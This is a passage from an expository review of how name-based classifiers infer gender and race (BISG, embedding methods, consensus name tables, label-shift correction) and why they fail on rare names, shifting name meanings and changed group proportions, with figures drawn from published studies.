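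The count of 2,077 SSA test names missing from the Yahoo training set is also smaller than it should be. The training set contains only 70 percent of Yahoo's distinct names, chosen at random, so even if every SSA test name occurred in the Yahoo data, about 30 percent of them, or 5,900, should have been missing from the training set. Perhaps the researchers removed SSA names found anywhere in the Yahoo data. The 2,077 would then be names that none of the 100 million users had, which would make them an odd sample of American names.

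The Yahoo column has the opposite problem. Hu and colleagues don't say that they removed the SSA training names from the Yahoo test set. If they did not, the SSA model had probably seen many of the common names in that set, such as David or Jennifer. The Yahoo model had seen none of them, because the Yahoo split put each distinct name in either training or testing. The overlap would favour the SSA model, and its transfer loss would be larger than 0.081 if neither model had seen the test names. The wider gap for rare names, few of which are in the SSA list, fits this account, although rare names are also harder for other reasons.

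Errors in the Yahoo labels affect a different part of the drop. In the SSA data practically everyone named John is male, but in the Yahoo data 2.3 percent of Johns are registered as women and 5.4 percent of Marys as men. Some users may have picked the wrong option or given a false name. If 2.5 percent of men and 2.5 percent of women had the wrong label, even a classifier that always predicted the true gender would reach an AUC of only 0.975. Label errors could therefore account for about half of the 0.046 attributed to harder names in the table. They explain little of the transfer loss, since both models are tested on the same wrong labels. The SSA labels are not perfect either, since the agency doesn't edit its records and warns that the recorded sex may be wrong.

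### Why names seen only once helped

Keeping rare names in the training data improved the linear model's performance on new names, even though rare names have noisy labels. A name with one bearer takes its label from one person, whose record may be wrong. Hu and colleagues trained the model only on Yahoo names with at least a given number of users, then scored it on SSA names that were not in the training data. The per-name AUC was 0.902 with a minimum of 100 users, 0.940 with five, 0.951 with two, and 0.958 with no minimum. Going from a minimum of 100 users to none cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 9.8 to 4.2 percent.

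Rare names help because the model learns letter patterns that many names share. Suppose that 1,000 names, each seen once, have the same ending, and that 900 of them belong to women. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong at random, about 860 of the names will be labeled female instead of 900, so the ending will be only a slightly weaker sign that a name is a woman's. If the developer discards the 1,000 names, the model may never see the ending.

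The effect is strong in this model because it treats each distinct name as one training example, labeled with the name's majority label. John, with 2.4 million users, counts the same as a name with one user. Names with only one user therefore make up 72 percent of the training examples. The test names, which by design did not occur in training, are likely to be unusual too.

Part of the improvement could come from a change in the test names, because a higher threshold leaves fewer names in the training data and so fewer SSA names that overlap with it. Hu and colleagues don't say whether they used the same test names at every threshold.

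### Names missing from the census tables

Frequency tables omit many rare names, and the census surname list behind BISG omits most surnames. The 2020 census counted 7.8 million different surnames, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday in April 2026. The 156,620 surnames on the published list are 2 percent of these but cover 90 percent of the people. The other surnames average about four bearers each.

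The 10 percent is a national average, and the share is higher in some populations. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, matched the 2010 list to articles by scientists at American institutions and found no entry for the first author's surname in 18.75 percent of them. In samples of one million voters each from Florida and North Carolina, Dasanaike and Imai found that 12.3 percent had unlisted surnames. The table shows how these 246,721 people differ from the other voters. Its last column can be calculated from the other two and the size of each group.

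| Group | Share of voters with listed surnames (%) | Share of voters with unlisted surnames (%) | Group members who are unlisted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 67.0 | 51.1 | 10 |
| Black | 18.4 | 10.9 | 8 |
| Hispanic | 10.1 | 30.7 | 30 |
| Asian | 2.1 | 3.4 | 19 |

The paper's introduction puts the unlisted share of Hispanic voters at only 10 to 12 percent, but its counts give about 30.

The number of Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames is surprising, since Hispanic surnames are unusually concentrated. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), 14.2 percent of Hispanic Americans have one of their group's ten most common surnames, compared with 4.4 percent of White Americans. Compound surnames may explain this. The unlisted Hispanic surnames that Dasanaike and Imai print include Martinez-Vega and Reyes-Vidales, combinations that few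 people have. Splitting such names and looking up each half would be a simple remedy, but their comparison doesn't include it.

When a voter's surname is unlisted, standard BISG can use only the voter's neighbourhood. Dasanaike and Imai found that for Hispanic and Asian voters with unlisted surnames, it did barely better than a classifier with no information about the individual.

### Filling the gap with averages, longer tables and first names

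The simplest way to handle unlisted names is to give each one the average racial shares of some population. Kozlowski and colleagues warn against using the national shares. They estimate that 24.5 percent of the scientists whose surnames were on the list were Asian, compared with 5.0 percent in the census, so national shares would add too many Black and Hispanic authors and too few Asian ones. They recommend using the average for listed people in the researcher's own data, or for a closer group such as the author's discipline. This suits the target population better, but it assumes that unlisted people resemble listed ones. That assumption fails among the Florida and North Carolina voters, where it would put the Hispanic share of unlisted people at about 10 percent when the actual share is 31 percent.

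A longer list of names covers more people. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023), in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, compiled 338,000 surnames from the voter files of six southern states that record race. In a test that left out one state at a time, adding these data to the census list reduced the share of voters assigned to the wrong race from 16.7 to 13.2 percent. The method still missed 41 percent of Asian Americans, down from 50 percent.

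Longer tables again have the problem of rare names, whose racial make-up is hard to estimate from a few bearers. Rosenman and colleagues dropped names with fewer than 25 entries, but they had combined seven voter files per state, so a name could pass with only four people who stayed registered throughout. A longer list can also lack names that a shorter one includes. About 11 percent of the surnames on the 2010 census list are missing from the southern list, mostly because they fell below the 25-entry limit.

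In 2026 the Census Bureau published data on first names for the first time since 1990, including the racial make-up of 53,616 names. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) multiplies the BISG terms by each race's share of people with the first name, divided by that race's national share. Among the voters with unlisted surnames, 91.8 percent have a listed first name, and BIFSG predicted their race substantially better than BISG. But for every group except Hispanic voters, BIFSG was still much less accurate for people with unlisted surnames than for people with listed ones.

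### Text embeddings

Dasanaike and Imai's method, eBISG, estimates the racial make-up of an unlisted surname from names that resemble it. It uses a text embedding model, a neural network trained on billions of pairs of texts, to turn each name into a list of 1,024 numbers. Similar strings get similar lists, and so do surnames with a common linguistic origin, in general. A second, much smaller network learns from the 156,620 listed surnames to convert these numbers into probabilities for six racial groups. For an unlisted surname, the researcher runs both networks and uses the resulting probabilities in the BISG formula in place of the national shares. Listed surnames keep their census figures.

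Like a character model, this method can handle any name, but its embedding model has already been trained on text in many languages. Its embeddings may therefore contain information about foreign names that are absent from the census list. The method still has to generalize from surnames with at least 100 bearers to rarer ones, which may follow different patterns.

Dasanaike and Imai also built a version for full names. It embeds the first, middle and last name as one string, so it can pick up combinations that BIFSG misses because it treats the first name and surname as independent within each racial group. This matters most for Asian Americans, whose ethnic groups have distinctive pairings of first names and surnames. For a North Carolina voter with the surname Reyes-Vidales, the model gave a 92.7 percent probability of being Hispanic before considering the address. If the voter's neighbourhood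 were 70 percent White, 20 percent Black, 5 percent Hispanic, 2 percent Asian and 3 percent other, standard BISG would put the probability at 5 percent. With the full-name estimate in place of the national shares, the same formula gives about 83 percent.

### Training on four states and testing on two others

The census tables don't include full names, so the full-name model needs voter files. Sood and Laohaprapanon, who trained their network on Florida voters alone, warned in 2018 that naming patterns may differ between states. To check for this, Dasanaike and Imai trained the full-name model on two million voters from Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina, and tested it on the samples from North Carolina and Florida.

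Among voters with unlisted surnames, the full-name model had the highest precision at every level of recall for all four main racial groups. For these voters only, the table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each group's predicted and true share of a census tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people).

| Group and state | Standard BISG | Surname embedding | Full-name embedding |
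|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, North Carolina | 12.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Hispanic, Florida | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Asian, North Carolina | 6.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Asian, Florida | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Black, North Carolina | 10.0 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| Black, Florida | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| White, North Carolina | 13.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| White, Florida | 12.2 | 11.3 | 7.5 |

The full-name model cut the error for Hispanic voters by 75 percent in North Carolina but by only 34 percent in Florida. Dasanaike and Imai attribute the weaker result to the training states, which have few Hispanic voters. In the files that Rosenman and colleagues used, Hispanic voters made up 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the electorate in the four training states, 2.8 percent in North Carolina and 17.1 percent in Florida. The training data therefore contained few Hispanic names, and the model's predictions also reflect the low share of Hispanic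 voters in those states. For Black voters the error fell by 47 percent in North Carolina and 16 percent in Florida, perhaps because more of Florida's Black voters have Haitian or other Caribbean names that are rare in the training states.

Dasanaike and Imai compare the model with BISG but report no full-name model trained on Florida or North Carolina voters, so the test can't show how much accuracy the model lost outside the states it was trained on. They expect smaller gains outside the South and suggest that researchers train on voter files closer to their target population where they can. The surname version avoids this limitation because it learns only from national census data, but it is less accurate.

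The improvement is modest across the whole electorate because nearly 88 percent of voters have listed surnames, for which the census figures are still used. When Dasanaike and Imai scored all voters together, the full-name model reduced the error for Hispanic voters from 4.5 to 4.0 points in North Carolina and from 3.3 to 2.9 in Florida.

Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) present a newer method in *ℓBISG* that does not use the census name table. They asked a language model for surnames typical of each group, kept up to 1,000 per group, and used embeddings to measure how closely every other surname resembled those on each list. Resemblance alone can be misleading because, for example, the Asian list includes Lee, so names similar to Lee score as Asian, although most Florida voters called Lee are White or Black. To correct for this, the method sorts names into clusters and estimates each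 cluster's racial make-up from the neighbourhoods where people with those names live.

Chasalow and colleagues also tried their method as a supplement to standard BISG, using it only for unlisted surnames. Predictions improved for Hispanic voters in Florida and North Carolina but hardly changed for the other groups. Hispanic surnames are easy to recognize from their spelling, but Black and White Americans share many surnames, so a better guess about an unlisted surname does less to tell them apart. First names can help, but when Chasalow and colleagues used their method for first names missing from the census table, it predicted race less well than standard BIFSG, which ignores those names.

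## The same name in different countries and decades

Classifiers make errors on rare names because they have too little data on them. They can also make errors on common names whose usual gender differs between corpora, a problem called concept shift. Andrea is a man's name mainly in Italy and usually a woman's name elsewhere. Leslie changed over time. In *Jane, John … Leslie?*, Blevins and Mullen (2015) report that 92 percent of American babies named Leslie were boys in 1900 and 96 percent were girls in 2000.

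The gender associated with the name Jan varies by country and decade. In American birth data, 82 percent of babies named Jan in 1965 were girls, while 86 percent in 1998 were boys. Blevins and Mullen suspect that these are two different names, an English one for women and a Scandinavian one for men. If so, the apparent change over time may come from a change in which families used the name.

Such names cause many of the errors in practice. VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring gender from first names*, tested several tools on 32,968 cancer-trial authors. Two commercial services, genderize.io and Gender API, most often got Andrea wrong when they had only the first name. A lookup in American birth data most often got Jan wrong. The lookup mislabelled 2.6 percent of the men it labelled and 1.0 percent of the women, while every other tool made more mistakes on women. One would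 expect the lookup to do worse on men if some European men have names that Americans give to girls.

### Why more training data does not help

Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of Leslies born in the United States in 1900 and in 2000. A classifier that uses only the name must give them all the same label. The table shows the percentage it labels correctly.

| Rule | Born in 1900 | Born in 2000 | Both together |
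|---|---|---|---|
| Label every Leslie male | 92 | 4 | 48 |
| Label every Leslie female | 8 | 96 | 52 |
| Choose the label by birth year | 92 | 96 | 94 |

Neither of the first two rules works for both groups, and picking labels at random gives a result between theirs. The type of classifier makes no difference, since a character model and a frequency table both receive the same six letters as input.

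More data only makes the estimate more precise. With 100 Leslies drawn from the mixed corpus, the estimated share of women would be 52 percent with a standard error of 5 points, so the classifier might choose either label. With a million, the standard error would be 0.05 points, and the classifier would certainly choose "female" and still be wrong about 48 percent of the people. Adding more births from 2000 alone would not help either, because it would only increase the classifier's confidence in a label that is wrong for 92 percent of the older group.

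A model trained on births from 2000 correctly classifies about 8 percent of the Leslies born in 1900, while a model trained on births from 1900 correctly classifies about 92 percent of them. The transfer loss for this name is 84 points, even though the name is fairly easy to classify within each corpus. Removing the loss requires information that is not in the name, such as a birth year or a country.

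### Matching names to birth years

Blevins and Mullen built a software package, gender, that looks up a name in the records for the person's year of birth. For 1935, the Social Security data list 974 boys and 93 girls named Sidney, so a Sidney born that year has a 91.3 percent probability of being male. Among Sidneys born in 2012, 60.7 percent were girls. If the year is uncertain, the package adds up the counts for a range of years. For the 1930s, it finds 9,413 boys and 697 girls, so a Sidney born in that decade has a 93.1 percent probability of being male.

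Historians often have to estimate the range of birth years from some other date. When Blevins and Mullen studied about 80,000 American history dissertations, they assumed that each author was between 25 and 45 when they finished, so for a dissertation from 1970 they would use births from 1925 to 1945.

The early Social Security data also need a correction, because about 70 percent of the people listed as born in 1900 are women. Registration began after 1935, when this generation was nearing retirement, and women tend to live longer. The package assumes that equal numbers of boys and girls were born each year and rescales the counts to match. Suppose 60 women and 40 men born in 1900 share a name. Dividing each count by that gender's share of the records gives 60 ÷ 0.7 = 86 and 40 ÷ 0.3 = 133, so the rescaled counts make the name 61 percent male. The package's authors recommend using census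 records instead for births before 1930.

Blevins and Mullen illustrate the method with examples such as an invented list of six newspaper editors called Madison, Morgan or Jan, in which adding the birth years changes four of the labels from female to male. They do not measure the method's accuracy on people of known gender.

You, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Binary Gender Labels*, tested whether birth years help classify names from American, French and Canadian birth records as female, male or neutral. They counted a name as neutral in a given year if girls and boys each made up at least 10 percent of its bearers. Adding the year raised the accuracy of a BERT network trained on the American names from 88.1 to 89.6 percent. On the same names, it lowered the accuracy of three of the five large language models they tested without training them on the task.

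However, adding the year helped one of these models, GPT-3.5, choose between male and female, which is an improvement for a researcher who needs only those two labels. On American names whose label had changed over time, accuracy rose from 86.3 to 95.2 percent for men's names and from 92.4 to 93.7 percent for women's. Accuracy on neutral names fell from 31.8 to 3.9 percent because the model almost always chose one gender. Under the study's definition, a name given to boys 88 percent of the time is neutral, so "male" counts as an error even though it is right for most people with that name.

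### A consensus of 36 sources

Many datasets include neither a birth year nor a country, so researchers usually use a table that combines data from many countries and gives each name its most common gender worldwide. Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023), in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, built one from 36 public sources, including the Social Security data, a database of Olympic athletes and Wikidata. The sources cover more than 150 countries and 500,000 names.

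The sources vary in quality, and there is no ground truth to check them against. The researchers therefore adapted Cultural Consensus Theory, a method anthropologists use to work out a group's shared beliefs from its members' answers. The adapted method uses two equations to estimate each name's gender and each source's reliability at the same time.

The reliability c of a source is the probability that it lists a name under the consensus gender. For a given name, multiply together c for every source that lists it as female and 1 − c for every source that lists it as male, and call the product A. Then do the reverse, with 1 − c for "female" and c for "male", and call that product B. A is the chance of getting these listings if the consensus is female, and B is the chance if it is male. The probability z that the consensus is female is then:

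z = A ÷ (A + B)

The second equation updates the reliability of each source. It is the source's average agreement with the consensus over all M names:

c = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (z if the source lists the name as female, 1 − z if it lists the name as male)

The algorithm starts with c = 0.9 for every source and alternates between the two equations until the values stop changing. Suppose two of three sources list a name as female and one lists it as male. At first A = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and B = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, so z is 0.90. If the third source disagrees with the others on many more names, its reliability might fall to 0.6. Then A = 0.324 and B = 0.006, and z rises to 0.98.

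The method assumes that every name has a single consensus gender, which is false for names like Andrea. If most sources list Andrea as female, the method rates an Italian register as slightly less reliable for correctly listing it as male. Users can avoid this by running the method only on sources from the country they are studying.

The weighting mattered very little. A simple average of the 36 sources gave the same label for more than 99 percent of people. Using many sources mattered much more. On one test set, the average labelled 96.8 percent of people and got 95.5 percent of those right, for a total accuracy of 92.4 percent. The Social Security data alone labelled 82.1 percent and got 93.1 percent of those right, for a total accuracy of 76.4 percent.

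### How many people have ambiguous names

Van Buskirk and colleagues also sorted names by how much they reveal about gender. They measured this by entropy, which for a name whose bearers have a share p of women is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A name's entropy is 0 bits if all its bearers have the same gender and 1 bit if they are evenly split. A name counts as informative if its entropy is at most 0.47 bits, the value when 90 percent of its bearers are of one gender.

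If a name's entropy is higher, the researchers recalculate it within each country and take a weighted average, then do the same by decade. A name with an average of at most 0.47 bits by country is "gendered given country". A name that meets this limit only by decade is "gendered given decade", and a name that fails both tests is weakly gendered.

This scheme classifies Leslie as weakly gendered, although a birth year would be enough to infer the gender of many Leslies. In the American data, the name's gender entropy is 0.40 bits for births in 1900 and 0.24 for births in 2000, but almost 1 for births in 1950, when 52 percent of the babies named Leslie were girls. The average for these three years is 0.55, which is over the limit and may explain the classification.

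The researchers applied the scheme to three sets of academics: published authors from many fields, researchers in language processing, and American faculty members who had stated their gender in a survey. The table gives the percentage of people with each kind of name and the consensus method's accuracy on those names. Some of the percentages are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Kind of name | Published authors (5,778) | Language-processing researchers (10,464) | American faculty (7,188) | Accuracy |
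|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, at least 10 records | 76.2 | 83.2 | 88.0 | about 99 |
| Informative, fewer than 10 records | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 | about 93 |
| Depends on country | 8.9 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 78 to 85, with the row below |
| Depends on decade | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Weakly gendered | 8.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | about 70 |
| Not in any source | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 | no label |

Between 80 and 90 percent of people have informative names, so most classifiers will do well on most people. The share of decade-dependent names is tiny partly because a name that passes the tests for both country and decade dependence goes in the country row.

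Accuracy on names whose usual gender varies by country and decade was 85 percent for the published authors and 78 percent for the American faculty. Leaving out Jean and Robin reduces this gap from 7 points to 3. Both are men's names in the worldwide consensus and among the published authors, but not among the American faculty. Most of the published authors named Jean are French.

### Does knowing the country help?

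Van Buskirk and colleagues conclude that extra information such as a country is unlikely to improve accuracy much. They used Ethnea, a program that predicts ethnicity from a full name, and converted each prediction to a country or group of countries. They then relabelled the country-dependent names using only the data for those countries. Accuracy did not change significantly in two of the three sets and fell in the third. The new label differed from the old one in only 12 percent of cases.

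This does not fully test the claim, because the country was itself guessed from the name. A known country could help more, but a rough calculation suggests that the overall gain would still be small. If it raised accuracy on country- and decade-dependent names to 95 percent, the gain would be 10 points for 9.1 percent of the published authors and 17 points for 5.2 percent of the American faculty. Overall accuracy would rise by only about 0.9 points in each group.

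*Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) supports this estimate outside academia. The study tested three services on 11,999 marathon finishers of 137 nationalities, using the gender and nationality recorded at races in 2025. It tested genderize.io and Gender API on first names, and NamSor, which also uses surnames, on full names. The table gives the percentage of runners whom each service mislabelled or left unlabelled.

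| Service | All runners, no country | All runners, with country | Europeans, no country | Asians, no country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 12.8 |
| genderize.io | 8.0 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 17.3 |
| Gender API | 8.7 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 |

Supplying runners' nationalities increased the number of correct labels by 136 for Gender API, 54 for genderize.io and 4 for NamSor. NamSor may gain so little because it can already infer a name's origin from the surname. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018) found in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* that NamSor distinguished the German-sounding Andrea Schmidt from the Italian Andrea Bocelli. The use of surnames may also help explain NamSor's much lower error rate for European runners.

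The country made a larger difference for one language model. *Gender Inference* (Alexopoulos, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT on 134,732 Olympic athletes from 1896 to 2016. ChatGPT's F1 score for women was 91.3 with the first name only, 94.6 with the country added, and 95.6 with the country and surname. NamSor's score rose less, from 91.5 to 92.8.

Specifying a country can also lower the share of names labelled correctly, because it limits a service like genderize.io to records from that country and leaves more names unlabelled. In tests by VanHelene and colleagues, it cut genderize.io's share of wrong labels from 2.6 to 2.1 percent but raised its share of missing labels from 1.2 to 2.5 percent. The effect was much stronger for the Chinese names that Pipal and colleagues tested. Specifying China raised conditional accuracy by 3.3 points but cut coverage by 29.3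 points, so total accuracy fell by about 19 points, to 36.9 percent.

The country in a record may also be the wrong one. VanHelene and colleagues had only the country of each author's institution, and Santamaría and Mihaljević warn against treating this as the name's origin, since academics often move abroad. When the country was supplied, Jan became the name that genderize.io most often got wrong. One likely reason is that a Dutch or Norwegian Jan working at an American hospital was then assigned the gender usual for Jan in the United States.

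The marathon study supports the conclusion of Van Buskirk and colleagues only for living adults from a mix of countries. In a corpus from one country, the worldwide consensus may be wrong for a much larger share of people, as it was for Jean and Robin among the American faculty. It may also be wrong for more people in historical records. Alexopoulos and colleagues report that NamSor scored 92.8 for all female Olympic medallists, compared with 95.5 in an earlier test of only the medallists from 1960 to 2008. They suggest that changes in how people used names before 1960 may explain the difference, though the two tests also took place years apart.

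### Accuracy by origin of name

In the marathon results, a runner's region affects accuracy far more than whether the service knows the runner's nationality. Santamaría and Mihaljević had found a similar pattern in December 2017, when they tested five services on 5,779 academic authors. The table gives the percentage of names that each service mislabelled or left unlabelled.

| Service | European names | African names | Asian names |
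|---|---|---|---|
| Gender API | 2.8 | 5.4 | 17.6 |
| NamSor | 2.7 | 6.5 | 34.6 |
| genderize.io | 5.1 | 10.4 | 32.8 |
| NameAPI | 8.1 | 15.1 | 37.7 |
| gender-guesser | 7.5 | 24.4 | 51.7 |

Missing labels cause much of the difference. Gender-guesser, a free program with a hand-checked list of about 45,000 names, was wrong about only 6.4 percent of the Asian names it labelled. The names' origins are also uncertain, because the researchers inferred them with NamSor, one of the services they tested.

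When VanHelene and colleagues tested genderize.io on the same authors in November 2023, it labelled 92.5 percent correctly, up from 85.7 percent in 2017. Gender API's accuracy barely changed, from 92.1 to 92.8 percent.

Asian names remain the hardest to classify, but results vary widely by country. In the Olympic data, NamSor's F1 score for women, given the first name and country, was 94.6 for Japan and 75.0 for China, Taiwan and Hong Kong together. Many Chinese names lose information about gender when written in Latin letters, and knowing the country cannot restore it. Concept shift is a different problem, because a name like Andrea is easy to label once the country is known.

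The ranking of services also depends on the origin of the names. NamSor was the most accurate for the marathon runners, but *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports a manual check of 200 names in which genderize.io was right for 95 percent of Persian names and NamSor for 86 percent. On English names, the two were almost equal, at 98 and 97.5 percent. Combining methods may therefore help. In *Inferring gender from name*, Krstovski, Lu and Xu (2023) compared existing approaches on several large sets of labelled names, and their two hybrid methods did better than any single one. Van Buskirk and colleagues, however, expected little from combining methods further.

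Recent studies still use these tools in ways that expose them to such errors. *The Legibility Gap* (2026), a study of gender equity across cultures, mainly uses gender-guesser, whose name list dates from about 2008. It also uses genderize.io without specifying a country, and assigns each name the more likely gender.

Other researchers rely on error rates measured on a different population. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026), a study of scientific teams, chose NamSor partly because an earlier test had found that it mislabelled only about 2 percent of names. That test covered physicians in Switzerland, most of whom came from Western Europe. When the researchers compared NamSor's labels with hand-checked ones for 384 authors in their own data, 12 percent did not match.

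## A different mix of groups in the target population

Classifiers also make errors because of label shift, in which the groups' shares of the population change but their naming habits stay the same. This is common in race prediction, where one dataset may be 13 percent Black and the next 46 percent. Users can often correct for it with simple arithmetic, without retraining the model.

### Correcting a prediction for new group shares

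Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule. Let S stand for the source corpus and T for the target corpus. The probability that a person with name n belongs to group g is then:

P_S(g | n) = P(n | g) × P_S(g) ÷ P_S(n)

P_T(g | n) = P(n | g) × P_T(g) ÷ P_T(n)

P(n | g) is the share of the group's members who have the name. It needs no subscript because label shift leaves it unchanged. Dividing the second equation by the first removes it:

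P_T(g | n) = P_S(g | n) × [P_T(g) ÷ P_S(g)] × [P_S(n) ÷ P_T(n)]

The last factor is the same for every group, so the user doesn't need to calculate it. The user multiplies each predicted probability by the group's target share divided by its training share, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker describe this procedure in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. It is meant for classifiers trained on data with unrealistic class proportions, such as data from medical studies that recruit patients and healthy people separately.

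Suppose that a name is 1.5 times as common among Black Americans as among White Americans, and that hardly anyone else has it. A model trained on equal numbers of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people gives its bearers a 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60 percent chance of being Black and a 40 percent chance of being White. The population of the United States is about 12.6 percent Black and 59.3 percent White, while each group made up 25 percent of the training data:

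Black: 0.60 × 12.6 ÷ 25 = 0.30

White: 0.40 × 59.3 ÷ 25 = 0.95

Dividing each by their sum gives a 24 percent chance of being Black. If the person instead comes from a set of business borrowers, described below, with 559,667 Black and 449,137 White members, the same calculation gives 65 percent. The best label changes from "White" to "Black" even though the model's output is the same.

With equal groups, a name more common among Black people than among White people gets the label "Black". With the national shares, the name has to be 59.3 ÷ 12.6 = 4.7 times as common. Among the borrowers, it needs to be only 0.8 times as common. With only two groups, the correction moves the cut-off but does not change the ranking of the names. Label shift therefore does not affect the AUC, but it can greatly change accuracy, precision and F1.

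BISG multiplies each of a surname's racial shares by P(r | g) ÷ P(r), which is in effect a label-shift correction that treats each neighbourhood as a separate target population.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that people in the same group have the same names in both corpora. Greengard and Gelman (2024), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, tested this assumption in isolation for BISG. They calculated every term of the formula from Florida's 2020 voter file and predicted the race of the voters in that same file, so any error had to come from the assumption. The state totals were close, with 2.1 percent too few Black voters and 1.9 percent too many Hispanic voters. The county totals were much worse. BISG undercounted Hispanic voters in 88 percent of counties, and by at least 25 percent in nearly half of them. The undercount was typical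 of counties with few Hispanic voters. Perhaps Hispanic people there are more likely to have surnames like Smith than those in Miami.

A correction also can't account for groups that were missing from the training data. Sood and Laohaprapanon left multiracial and Native American voters out of ethnicolr's training data, so the program gives those groups no probability to adjust.

The correction also needs predicted probabilities that are right for the source corpus, and neural networks tend to be over-confident. If the model gave 80 percent for the name above when the evidence supported only 60, correcting to national shares would yield 46 percent instead of 24. The usual fix is to divide the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Sipka and colleagues cite evidence that label shift also calls for adding a separate constant to each group's score. *Label Shift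 Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still gives over-confidence as a reason to calibrate a classifier before correcting it. Calibration on the source corpus cannot replace the correction, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier gives the wrong probabilities once the groups' shares change. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows this with two groups that go from 50 percent each to 20 and 80.

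The user often does not know the target shares but can estimate them from unlabelled names. Suppose a classifier labels 80 percent of Black people and 20 percent of everybody else in the source corpus as Black. If it labels 32 percent of the target names as Black, the Black share s solves 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.32, so s is 20 percent. If it labels only 10 percent as Black, the equation gives a negative share. Sipka and colleagues found such impossible answers to be common in practice. Their method considers only shares between 0 and 100 percent and picks the ones that best explain the observed labels.

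Another method starts with each group's share of the training data, corrects everyone's probabilities, averages them to get new shares, and repeats until the shares settle. Both methods require the distribution of names within each group to be the same in the source and target, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls the strongest of the conditions for the first method. If Hispanic people in the target have less typical names than those in the source, the classifier will find fewer of them, and the user will conclude that the target has fewer Hispanic people than it does.

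### A test on business borrowers

Race classifiers are hard to compare because their developers test them on different populations. Sood and Laohaprapanon tested ethnicolr on Florida voters, 14.5 percent of whom were Black. Xie (2021), in *Predicting Ethnicity from Names with rethnicity*, trained a similar network on the same voter file, but with 104,632 people of each race and gender, and tested it on a set split equally among the four races. The F1 score for Black people was 0.55 for ethnicolr and 0.73 for rethnicity, and Xie concluded that rethnicity was much better at recognising minorities.

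Li (2023), in *Can We Trust Race Prediction?*, tested both programs on the same people. The test data came from the Paycheck Protection Program, a federal scheme that lent money to small businesses during the pandemic. The government published borrowers' names, and some borrowers had stated their race. Li began with 11.5 million loans from April 2020 to May 2021, removed company names using a list of over 1,000 words such as "llc", and kept about 1.2 million records with a person's name and race. These records came from 85 percent of the country's postal areas. As far as Li knew, no existing classifier had been trained on them, so none would have the advantage of being tested on its own training data.

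The borrowers' racial mix differed from the country's, though. About 46 percent were Black and 37 percent White, partly because the program gave priority to minority-owned businesses in its final months. Li points out that a name like Dorothy Brown reveals very little about whether its bearer is Black or White. A model that labels too many people with such names Black will do well where Black people are the largest group and badly where most people are White. Li therefore drew a sample of 200,000 borrowers in roughly the national proportions, with 13 percent Black.

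Li also trained a network on voter records from all 50 states, in which most of the race labels come from an ethnicity field rather than the voters' own answers. Like Xie, Li used equal numbers of each group. The table gives the scores for Black borrowers when each model uses only the name. The last column is calculated for a sample with the original 46 percent, as explained below.

| Model | Groups in training | Precision | Recall | F1, 13% Black | F1, 46% Black (calculated) |
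|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's model | equal | 0.589 | 0.705 | 0.642 | 0.79 |
| ethnicolr | unequal, mostly White | 0.673 | 0.469 | 0.552 | 0.62 |
| rethnicity | equal | 0.386 | 0.763 | 0.513 | 0.77 |

Rethnicity came last on the national sample, although it found the most Black borrowers. Its recall was the same as in Xie's own test, 0.76, and so was its recall for White people, 0.68. Its precision for Black people fell from 0.70 to 0.386. This is the pattern that label shift produces. Recall depends only on the names within a group, so it stays the same, while precision also depends on how many people outside the group are available to be mislabelled:

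precision = s × r ÷ [s × r + (1 − s) × f]

Here s is the group's share of the population, r is the recall, and f is the proportion of people outside the group whom the model wrongly places in it. Xie's test set had one White person for each Black person, and Li's sample had 4.7. Xie does not say which groups the wrongly labelled people came from. If three-quarters of them were White, Li's proportions alone would reduce rethnicity's precision to 0.38, almost exactly what Li measured.

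Training a model on groups of equal size also affects its estimates of group totals. Xie used rethnicity to estimate who gave money to American political campaigns in 2010, and attributed 18.0 percent of the money to Black donors. Sood and Laohaprapanon had attributed 7.9 percent to them using ethnicolr.

Li repeated the comparison on a random draw of 200,000 borrowers without adjusting the group proportions. Li reports that the final model again did best, but gives the results only in a chart and one sentence. The final model also uses postal areas and tables of name frequencies, and its F1 for Black borrowers on the national sample is 0.755. Li describes the full data as majority Black, but Black borrowers are only the largest group, at 46 percent.

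The formula gives a rough estimate of each model's F1 on that draw, shown in the last column of the table. The precision and recall on the national sample give an f of 3.4 percent for ethnicolr, 7.4 percent for Li's name-only model and 18.2 percent for rethnicity. These rates should hardly change, because White people make up about 70 percent of the non-Black borrowers in both samples. Li's model still has the highest F1, but rethnicity now scores well above ethnicolr. On these figures, rethnicity has a higher F1 than ethnicolr wherever more than about 17 percent of people are Black. Xie's ranking and Li's were each correct for the proportions in their own tests.

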